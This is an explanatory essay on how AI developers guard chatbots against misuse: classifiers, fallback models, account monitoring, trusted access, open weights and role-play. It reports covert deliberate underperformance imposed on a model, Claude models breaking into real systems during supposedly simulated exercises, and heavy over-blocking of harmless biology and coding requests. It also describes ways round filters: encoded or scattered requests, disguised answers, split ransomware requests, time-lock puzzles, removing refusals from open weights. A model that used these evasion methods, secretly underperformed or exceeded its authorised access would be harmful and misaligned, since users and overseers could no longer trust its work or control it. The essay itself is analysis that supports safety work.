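Much legitimate work requires the same steps as an attack. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can't make without growing the microbe that causes the disease. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the parts of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. A chatbot that couldn't explain how to isolate toxins would be safer, but it couldn't have helped them with this work.

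Security work has the same problem. A company may hire someone to break into its network in order to protect it, and that person needs to find the same weaknesses an intruder would. If a developer made a model unable to find them, attackers could still look for them with other tools, but defenders would lose some help.

Developers can try to remove an ability by leaving certain material out of the training data. AISI studied this method in October 2026 for specialised open-weight protein models. It found the method effective and selective, but warned that further training might restore the ability. The method is probably harder to use on a general-purpose chatbot, which can combine knowledge from many subjects and pick up abilities nobody planned, such as predicting how a virus shell assembles.

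### What a request leaves out

If a developer keeps an ability because it has good uses, the chatbot or its safeguards must judge each use. The text of a request often doesn't contain enough information for this:

| Request | Harmless sender | Harmful sender | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Explain how this known software flaw works." | An administrator repairing a server | An intruder | Who owns the server |
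| "Write an urgent email asking staff to open the attached form." | A payroll department | A fraudster | What is in the attachment |
| "Why do my cells keep dying?" | A student | Someone trying to make a weapon | What else they are working on |

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the example of phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or installing harmful software. The text of a phishing email can be identical to that of an ordinary work email. The harmful part is the attachment or linked web page, which the chatbot never receives, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

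The same problem arises with political propaganda, even if a model never writes anything false. A propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a real news story and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy which found that true but misleading posts on social media had 50 times the effect of false ones.

Asking users to explain their purpose helps only if they tell the truth. Anthropic says sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. A chatbot can't confirm where a user works or inspect their laboratory, though the company that runs it can verify some users' identities before giving them more access.

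Related requests may also be spread across separate conversations or accounts. A developer can learn little from a single question about growing cells. The question would be more worrying if the same person had spent a week asking how to spread a disease, but a system that reads each conversation separately can't link those requests.

### A hundred harmful requests in ten million

Even an accurate classifier will raise mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare enough. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of the others. It will flag 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones.

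| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 5,000 | 5,099 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,994,900 | 9,994,901 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 5,099 alarms are real, or about 2%. In general, if b is the share of requests that are harmful (the base rate), c is the share of harmful requests the classifier catches and w is the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags, then

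share of alarms that are real = cb / (cb + w(1 − b)).

A tester could easily miss this problem. If half the requests in a test set are harmful, b is 0.5, and 99.95% of the same classifier's alarms will be real. That share is higher than in use because harmful requests are 50,000 times as common in the test.

Catching more harmful requests would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. If the classifier caught all 100, it would still be about 2%. For half the alarms to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 0.001% of harmless requests, one-fiftieth of the original rate. Developers also don't know the true base rate. If only 10 of the 10 million requests were harmful, about 0.2% of the alarms would be real.

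Whether 2% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. Blocking every flagged request would inconvenience about 50 people for each harmful request it stopped. That many is reasonable if the harmful request might help someone make a biological weapon, but far too many if it is for a slightly more persuasive advertisement. Closing an account after one alarm would be unfair, because the user would be innocent 98% of the time. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.6 billion messages a day, a rate of 0.05% would mean 1.3 million false alarms a day.

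Looking at more than one request can help a great deal. An alarm from this classifier multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by 0.99/0.0005, or 1,980, which raises them from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 50. If a second request from the same person for the same purpose also sets off an alarm, and the classifier's errors are independent, the odds that the person means harm rise to about 39 to 1.

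False alarms are unlikely to be independent. A vaccine researcher who sets off one will probably set off another the next day for the same reason. A reviewer therefore has to look for something that wouldn't appear in ordinary vaccine research, such as an interest in making a disease harder to treat, instead of just counting alarms.

### Theoretical limits of filters

A better classifier would make fewer mistakes, but Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter can be completely reliable. Chatbots can write programs, and according to Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it will behave in a given way. A filter therefore can't always tell whether a program is harmful.

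Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones, but they point out that detecting harmful software is difficult in practice too. Even under the theorem, a filter could judge most programs correctly and block the ones it can't judge.

They next consider a chatbot that can encode its replies in any way the user asks. A coded reply is as harmful as the original if the user can decode it, and any innocent-looking text stands for a harmful one in some code. They conclude that a filter that doesn't know which codes the user can read would have to block every reply or none.

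This proof sets a higher standard than a real filter needs to meet. The user normally has to explain the code to the chatbot, so a filter that checks the whole conversation will also receive the explanation. Glukhov and colleagues reply that the explanation may itself be a program, which brings back the problem of predicting what it does. A developer can also block replies in unfamiliar codes, though this would inconvenience people with a good reason to use them. A code that turned a soup recipe into instructions for a bomb would have to contain most of the instructions.

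Glukhov and colleagues' argument about combining answers is harder to rebut. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, consists of functions that may each have ordinary uses. Someone who knows how the functions fit together could request them in separate conversations. Each answer would be harmless by itself, so even a filter that classified every request correctly would let them all through.

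Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem, with measures such as access controls and user monitoring. Developers could also limit a chatbot to replies they had approved in advance, but the chatbot would no longer be general-purpose.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reach a similar conclusion using cryptography. They rely on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a known amount of computing to solve. An attacker puts a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model solves the puzzle and answers the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle, so it can't tell the prompt from an innocent one.

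For this result, Ball and colleagues assume that time-lock puzzles are secure, that innocent prompts vary enough to hide a puzzle, and that the filter can't use the model's internal workings. They also assume that the filter does less computation than the model, which is realistic because a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and would need safeguards of its own. The model in the proof is much less realistic, because they construct it to look for hidden puzzles and obey the instructions inside. Ball and colleagues accept that this behaviour may be contrived, but argue that attacks which once looked artificial have caused real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2016.

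Ball and colleagues also prove that a filter checking the model's answers can be unable to tell some harmful answers from safe ones in any reasonable time, even if it computes for longer than the model does. This result applies only to harm that is difficult to recognise. Their example is a business plan that subtly steers a company away from certain customers. Plain instructions for making a weapon are much easier to recognise.

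Both papers show that perfect filtering is impossible under certain conditions. Neither estimates how many harmful requests a real filter would miss, so the proofs don't rule out a filter that stops 99% of them. The results of Ball and colleagues also don't rule out safeguards that examine a model's internal activity, or training that gives the model better judgement, which is the approach they favour.

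### Whether safety belongs in the model

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model can't judge whether a use is harmful without knowing its context, however good its judgement is. They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They think the main defences should be where the harm would happen rather than in the model. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, for example, work against phishing whether a person or a chatbot wrote the message.

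They make a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so they agree models should refuse to make them. They also see an advantage in developers reviewing accounts afterwards. A reviewer can read hundreds of a user's requests together and may have evidence of an actual attack, whereas a classifier has to judge each request immediately.

Their argument is strongest for phishing, where email providers have had decades to improve their defences. It is weaker for biological weapons, because no comparable defence exists against a new disease. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that information about pathogens was already available online and that the hard part was the practical work. The trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports this claim for 2025 models. But Anthropic says that Fable 5 can also give operational support on complex biological tasks,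 which is closer to the practical work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warned that a model would have to refuse all help with bioengineering to be sure of not helping a bioterrorist. Anthropic came close to this when it released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It accepted many false positives, meaning harmless requests that a safeguard blocks or diverts, because the harm it wanted to prevent could be catastrophic. So Narayanan and Kapoor were right that such a safeguard would block many harmless requests, but a developer may reasonably accept that. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues more generally that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it.

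Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make misuse considerably harder. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusal training isn't enough by itself, because even at Astra's rate, an attacker who made eight independent attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success.

OpenAI therefore adds information that the model lacks. It makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, and its monitoring of high-risk users covers more context than a single conversation. These measures answer much of the objection about missing context, but they make safety depend on the whole service, so a company that copied the model without the accounts and monitoring would not get the same protection.

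Defences outside the service are still necessary. Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators look at the whole chain of events that leads to a particular harm. For a biological weapon, that could include the sale of laboratory materials. Regulators and companies can strengthen controls along this chain without knowing which chatbot, if any, an attacker will use.

Time is the main reason to work on both kinds of defence. Haigh says that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, and expects open models comparable to Astra to appear during 2027. Anyone who downloads such a model can run it without the developer's account checks or monitoring. OpenAI's safeguards can delay widespread misuse by some months. Companies can use that time to follow the security centre's advice, such as repairing known flaws within hours instead of days.

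## Building safeguards in layers

Developers combine several safeguards because each one sometimes fails. Suppose a model's training makes it refuse 90% of harmful requests, and a classifier catches 95%. If the two fail independently, 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of harmful requests get past both. But if every request that gets past the classifier also gets past the model's training, 5% get through and the training adds no protection. Layers therefore work best when they rely on different information. A classifier can use the wording of a request, an account monitor may use a month of the user's behaviour, and an identity check can establish where the user works.

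Developers of commercial chatbots typically guard against misuse with usage rules, model training, classifiers, a fallback to a weaker model, and account monitoring. Some also offer trusted access, which gives vetted users a less restricted model than the public gets.

### Usage rules

Before sending a request, a user accepts terms that forbid uses such as developing weapons or breaking into other people's computers. These rules cost very little. They deter people with something to lose, such as a software company whose product depends on the chatbot, but they don't stop anyone willing to break them. They also give the developer grounds for closing an account, and the people who build the other safeguards can use them to decide what to look for.

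### From refusals to safe completions

For years, OpenAI trained its chatbots to either answer a request fully or refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to want. This works for openly malicious requests but works badly for dual-use ones, because the chatbot fully answers an attacker who sounds innocent and refuses a student who sounds suspicious.

OpenAI switched to "safe completions" with GPT-5 in August 2025. During training, it now assesses the safety of the answer instead of the user's intentions, and rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within the safety rules. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks how much electrical energy it takes to light a firework mixture. The older o3 model gave the full calculation. GPT-5 declined to give the details, explained why, and suggested safer ways to proceed.

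During reinforcement learning, OpenAI multiplies a score for helpfulness by a score for safety. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. Detailed dangerous instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it. If OpenAI had added the scores instead, the dangerous instructions would have received 1, almost as much as the refusal's 1.1.

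OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, and the two training methods on otherwise similar models. In both comparisons, safe completions made the models more helpful, and safer on dual-use requests. Unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful, which matters because no training method prevents every mistake.

The method depends on the model correctly identifying how much detail is too much. A general explanation that is useless to a beginner may still give an expert what they were missing. Someone can also combine several safe answers into something harmful, and a jailbreak can still cause the model to misidentify what it is writing.

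### Classifiers with written rules

A classifier adds a check from outside the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds them. The team begins with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the allowed topics include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while the blocked topics include acquiring, purifying and scaling up production of restricted chemicals. The allowed topics are essential because they stop the classifier from treating all chemistry as dangerous.

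Next, a language model without refusal training writes example requests in every category, along with harmless and harmful answers. The team translates and rewords these examples and adds known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifier will recognise the same content in other forms. It also adds harmless requests and answers collected from contractors. If a new danger appears, the team can edit the constitution and generate new examples without waiting for real cases of misuse.

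The 2025 system had two classifiers. One checked the user's request. The other checked the answer as the chatbot wrote it, estimating after each token how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and stopped the answer if the estimate went too high. In an automated test, the chatbot with the classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them.

The classifiers raised the share of real traffic that the chatbot refused by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run it. A company that spends $100 million a year running a chatbot would have to spend about $24 million more.

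The classifiers also had a weakness, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to the output classifier, which checked the answer without the request.

Disguises like these make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore get poor advice. But the researchers worry about the gap between the two disguises, because it suggests that attackers could find others that weaken the model even less.

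The 2026 version replaces the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which judges each part of the answer in light of the request. Red-teamers, who test a system by trying to get around its safeguards, found serious jailbreaks about half as often per attempt. But the new classifier cost about 50% more to run than the two checks it replaced.

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute needed by screening exchanges with a lighter classifier before the heavier one. The lighter classifier can raise many false alarms because it only passes suspicious exchanges on and doesn't block anything itself. It uses about a third as much compute as the heavier one and passes on about 10% of traffic. If the heavier classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the average is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the lighter classifier accounts for 77% of it. Together with a more efficient version of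 the heavier classifier, this cut the exchange classifier's compute by a factor of 5.4.

Since most of the remaining cost was in the first check, the team replaced it with a probe, which reuses numbers the chatbot has already computed while writing. If **h** is the list of these numbers at one token, the probe calculates

probability of harm = σ(**w** · **h** + b),

where **w** and b are values learned in training, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns any score x into a probability. This takes almost no extra computing.

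The team trained the probe on scores averaged over a run of tokens, because a probe that reacted to single tokens would flag every alarming word. Suppose one token scores 8 and the fifteen around it score −2 each. That one token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average score is about −1.4, which gives 20%.

In the final system, a probe screens every exchange, and a second probe and a separate classifier jointly judge the suspicious ones. The pair does better than either alone because they tend to pick up different signs of harm. The system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the original exchange classifier. If the 23.7% overhead from 2025 is a fair starting point, the new overhead would be roughly 1% (23.7% × 1.5 / 40), though the two studies tested safeguards on different models.

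The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial where its decisions didn't affect users. That is 500 flags per million requests, compared with about 3,800 extra refusals under the 2025 system. Most of the 500 are probably still false alarms, because harmful requests are rare.

### Falling back to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. When its classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. The same happened with suspected distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic reported that this fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions.

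Individual users can differ widely from an average like this. Someone who only drafts emails might never trigger a fallback, while a biologist might trigger one in nearly every session. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly on science questions.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers with a "safety margin", so that they also block some requests that are probably safe. A user who finds a minor way around a classifier then usually gets answers only to harmless requests within that margin. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

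Users lose less from fallback than from refusal, because Opus 4.8 is a good model and will give many of them what they need. Results for the next version, Fable 5.1, give a rough idea of how much they lose. Anthropic also offers this model to vetted users, with fewer restrictions, under the name Mythos 5.1. On the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 55.8%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Chance may explain part of the gap, but Anthropic says that fallbacks probably lowered Fable's scores.

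A fallback to a weaker model protects only against abilities that model lacks, so sending an attacker to Opus 4.8 doesn't prevent attacks it can help with. The right substitute can also differ by subject. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, cybersecurity requests went to Opus 4.8, while biology requests went to the newer Opus 5.

### Monitoring accounts

Monitoring can catch misuse that no single exchange reveals, but the developer has to keep records. With Fable 5, Anthropic began storing all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It promised not to train models on this data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Anthropic uses the records to investigate new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to find false positives.

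Some businesses had previously used Anthropic's models on the condition that the company stored nothing, which a bank or hospital may have good reasons to require. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new policy had "real costs" with customers.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, automated systems look for misuse, and by default the customer's own staff do any human review. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the model without data retention.

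This should work well against a rogue employee or an outsider with a stolen password, since the customer wants to catch both. It seems weaker when the customer's management is behind the misuse, because they would be reviewing alarms they had caused.

Monitoring is also weaker against patient attackers and those with many accounts. Anthropic says distillation campaigns often use thousands of fake accounts so that no single account looks unusual. It therefore changes the product as well as monitoring its use. For example, it no longer lets new users of its developer interface edit the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's reasoning, because distillers had used such edits to extract that reasoning.

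### Trusted access

Professional security testers need the help that Fable 5's classifiers block. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for such users on the same day as Fable 5. It is the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. At first, it was available only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of security teams and companies that run critical software.

Anthropic now takes applications for two programs, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program. A biologist who joins the second gets safeguards designed for professional biology research, but all other restrictions stay in place. This limits the damage if the biologist is dishonest or loses a password. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the same two programs for the latest version.

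Vetting lets developers learn who is asking and why, which they can't tell from the request alone. But it is slow and favours large institutions that the developer already knows. When Mythos 5.1 launched, only a set of US organisations had access. A small hospital in Kenya may need the tools to defend its network as much as an American bank does, but will probably wait much longer for them.

### A hidden limit on Fable 5

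Fable 5 also launched with a restriction that applied without notifying users. If someone asked for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models, Fable 5 would answer, but by design less well than it could. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page document. The company estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison, quoting the same document, adds that this traffic would come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

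The policy infuriated researchers. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's.

Hiding a safeguard can make it harder to evade, but it also makes poor answers harder to interpret. An attacker who sees a block knows the attempt has failed and can keep adjusting the request until the notice disappears. But if the limit is hidden, a programmer whose code fails can't tell whether the model made a mistake or a safeguard weakened the answer, and may spend days looking for the fault. A tester who measured Fable 5's skill at AI research would have recorded the weakened answers as its real ability.

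The policy also conflicted with what Anthropic tells its own models to do. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that under Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, separate from the classifiers' rules), Claude should make clear when it isn't helping, instead of secretly underperforming.

Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within about a day. Requests that trigger this classifier now go to a weaker model, and users see a notice when this happens. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new system.

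### Nineteen days offline

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

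The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. According to Anthropic, the order contained no details of the government's concern.

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company warned that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks like this one, nobody could release a new model.

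If those tests are right, the bypass itself provided almost no uplift. A government might still worry that someone who got past the classifiers in three days would soon find a way to do something worse. Anthropic answers that the researchers had reached only the safety margin, and that no one had found a jailbreak that allowed a wide range of harmful behaviour. That is reasonable, but at the time it rested largely on Anthropic's account of its own safeguards. Anthropic later said that US government testers had also examined the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

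Mythos 5 came back first, although it was the less restricted model. On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to give it to "certain trusted partners", in the words of the Commerce Secretary's letter (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The government's order concerned who could use the models, and Anthropic knew who its Mythos users were.

The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests from programmers doing ordinary coding and debugging.

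### Narrowing the blocks

In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for its biology classifier. It consulted experts, described harmless uses in much more detail, generated new training examples and retrained the classifier. In testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help users with lab results, symptoms and biology homework, and doctors with more clinical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

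If the update let through only harmless requests, at least 85% of the original biology fallbacks were false positives. Anthropic argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology. Accepting the false positives temporarily to avoid that delay seems reasonable, especially since the blocked users still got an answer from Opus.

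Fable 5.1 brought a similar change in cybersecurity, with about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The classifier's accuracy explains only part of this drop, because Anthropic also changed the rules. Fable 5.1 may now look for software vulnerabilities but may not write code that exploits them. Requests for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) still fall back to an Opus model. Most of what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do in June was find vulnerabilities.

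### Holding back a release

A developer can also withhold a model until its safeguards improve. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the pause will last until the company's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard.

Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, from November to January, as Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This delay has a different purpose, which is to give the company time to work on alignment (whether the model's own behaviour fits human values) and to protect its models from theft.

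The sceptical Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. Claude Fable 5.2 also came out on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement, so Anthropic already had a new product on sale. The release pause is easier to check than the training delay, since everyone will notice if Anthropic releases a new frontier model. But Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough, and outsiders can't easily judge how long it would have waited anyway.

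Holding back a model stops the public from misusing it, including through jailbreaks nobody has found yet. It also prevents every good use, and other companies may release equally capable models in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, therefore calls for laws that would apply to the whole industry.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI uses much the same layers. Its system card for GPT-5 describes a two-stage check for biology, in which a fast classifier first determines whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model checks whether the answer breaks the rules. OpenAI can ban the accounts of people who repeatedly seek dangerous help, and in extreme cases notify the police.

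OpenAI used fallback before it appeared in Fable 5. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it sent some requests that looked like cybersecurity risks to the weaker GPT-5.2. It also introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that lets users verify their identity to get fuller help with security work.

GPT-6 Astra treats higher-risk accounts more strictly. This probably inconveniences fewer ordinary users than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, when they diverted requests on whole subjects for nearly everyone. But the approach depends on judging accounts correctly, and an attacker can take over an account with a good record.

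The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Before releasing a model that reaches one to the public, the company must write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The framework mentions measures such as safety training and misuse detection but lets the team choose how to combine them. Google can therefore adapt its safeguards to each model, but users can learn less from the framework about what will happen to a particular request.

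### When anyone can download the model

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, gives up most of these layers, since the downloaded model runs without classifiers or accounts. Usage rules still apply, but the developer will rarely know who has broken them. The safeguards trained into the model remain, but users can remove them. In 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues showed that a simple change to the internal activity of 13 open-weight chatbots stopped most of their refusals, with little effect on their other abilities.

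Open weights also have benefits. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and researchers can examine how the model works. No government order can switch off the copies people already have, so a foreign company using an open model on 12 June would have lost nothing.

Developers of open models can also filter the training data, the method that AISI studied for protein models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of fairly small models. Filtering kept the models from learning this material through 10,000 steps of further training on it, far longer than other methods did, with little loss of general ability. But the models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, as an attacker with a search tool could.

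A developer can also measure the worst case before release. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, by training the larger one to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and cybersecurity tasks. The trained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level, and OpenAI released the weights. This test is sensible because it measures what an attacker could make of the model instead of how well the model refuses. However, it can miss later improvements, such as better training methods or tools, and the developer can't recall the weights once they are released.

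Someone who steals a closed model's weights can run it without the developer's classifiers, and a competitor who copies its abilities through distillation can publish the resulting model without safeguards. The safety of a closed model therefore depends partly on ordinary computer security.

Open models also limit what a closed model's safeguards can achieve. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, was among the models that could reproduce everything in the Amazon report, so blocking Fable 5 protected very little for those tasks. Fable 5's safeguards matter most for tasks that only the newest closed models can do.

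## Preventing misuse of role-play and simulated environments

People who expect a chatbot to refuse a harmful request sometimes present the request as part of a story, as a character's lines or as the output of an imaginary computer. Novelists, teachers and security staff have good reasons to use make-believe, so developers can't solve this by banning it and have to decide when a pretend setting should change the chatbot's answer.

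A chatbot can also make the opposite mistake and treat something real as pretend. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during exercises that the company had told them were simulated.

### What the text would do outside the story

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a formal framework for following instructions, resolving conflicts and respecting users' freedom. Anthropic does the same for Claude in its constitution, which it rewrote in January 2026. In role-play, both companies judge a reply mainly by what somebody could do with it outside the story.

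For the worst harms, a fictional setting doesn't change what a chatbot should refuse, because a working recipe for nerve gas is as dangerous in a novel as in a laboratory manual. The red-line principles in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rule out any help with terrorism, child abuse or biological weapons, and Anthropic's constitution has a similar list of limits that apply regardless of context or argument.

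Below that level, the setting matters for some kinds of content and not for others. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* describes the three groups OpenAI uses. OpenAI prohibits sexual content involving minors in every form. It restricts dangerous information, though a chatbot may translate or summarise a dangerous text that the user supplies, since this tells the user little new. It classes erotica and extreme gore as "sensitive", and the chatbot may write them in a suitable context such as fiction. This makes sense because gore can do harm mainly by upsetting the reader, and someone who asks for a battle scene expects blood. A dangerous recipe does harm when somebody follows it, even if it appears in a story.

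The stated purpose of a request can also change the answer when the information is fairly harmless. In OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, the 2024 announcement of the first version, the model should refuse a user who asks for shoplifting tips but give a list to a shopkeeper who asks which methods to look out for. A thief could pretend to own a shop, but OpenAI accepted this, classed it as misuse by a person rather than bad behaviour by the model, and left it to its usage policies.

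A chatbot can reasonably answer a question that a few people might use to shoplift, but not one that a few might use to make nerve gas. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to decide such cases by imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message. If one sender in 1,000 means harm and the worst he can do is steal some chocolate, Claude should help all 1,000. Even though the other 999 mean no harm, Claude should refuse them all if that one person could kill thousands of people.

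### A thriller, a practice terminal and a security test

A novelist might ask a chatbot for a scene in which a chemist makes poison gas in a rented garage. The chatbot can describe the chemist's fear, a smell the neighbours might notice and perhaps a knock at the door, while keeping the chemistry vague, as published thrillers usually do. The scene doesn't need quantities, temperatures or the order of the steps, and hardly any reader could tell whether they were right. OpenAI made much the same distinction when it revised the Model Spec in early 2025, allowing discussion of difficult ideas but not detailed instructions for causing harm.

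A novelist who values accuracy loses a little when the chatbot leaves out technical detail. She loses far more if it reacts to the subject itself and refuses to write the scene or makes the chemist repent halfway through. Chatbots already tend to play villains less well than heroes, and Anthropic's constitution describes refusing to engage with fiction as a fault.

A teacher might ask the chatbot to imitate a badly configured company server so that students can practise finding the faults. The chatbot can invent as many file lists, accounts and logs as the lesson needs, because they describe a machine that doesn't exist and nobody can use them to attack anything. The danger is in any output that would also work on a real machine. If a student opened a simulated file containing a virus, the chatbot would have to write a virus to display it. It can instead show a harmless placeholder and explain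 what the real file would do.

This is a real drawback for an advanced course, because students learning to analyse malicious software need samples of it. Their teacher would do better to use known samples on an isolated computer, which also keeps track of its files reliably. But a school without the money or the technician to set one up may have only the chatbot.

A claimed security exercise is harder to judge than a request for fiction. Suppose a user writes that a company has hired him to break into its network and asks for help. Unlike the setting of a novel, the network is real, and the chatbot can't check whether the company hired him. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had posed as security testers to get Claude's help with espionage.

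A chatbot should give little extra help to a user just because they claim to have permission for a security test. It can explain how testers agree on the limits of a test, review code the user supplies and help repair the flaws it finds. For attacks on live systems, developers rely on trusted access, which involves checking who the user is. These checks mean paperwork and delay for honest testers, and a defender who is still waiting for approval may face an attacker who has found another tool.

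### Role-play with teenagers

Role-play can itself be harmful for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced Under-18 Principles based on research into how teenagers develop. Under these principles, ChatGPT should not take part in romantic role-play with a teenager, or speak as a character in sexual or violent role-play, even if nothing in it is graphic. These limits apply even when the teenager says the request is fictional or educational.

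OpenAI is concerned about how acting out a love scene with a chatbot might affect a teenager, for example by encouraging an attachment to the chatbot. Although the scene contains no dangerous instructions, OpenAI is still judging it by its effects, which depend on who is reading.

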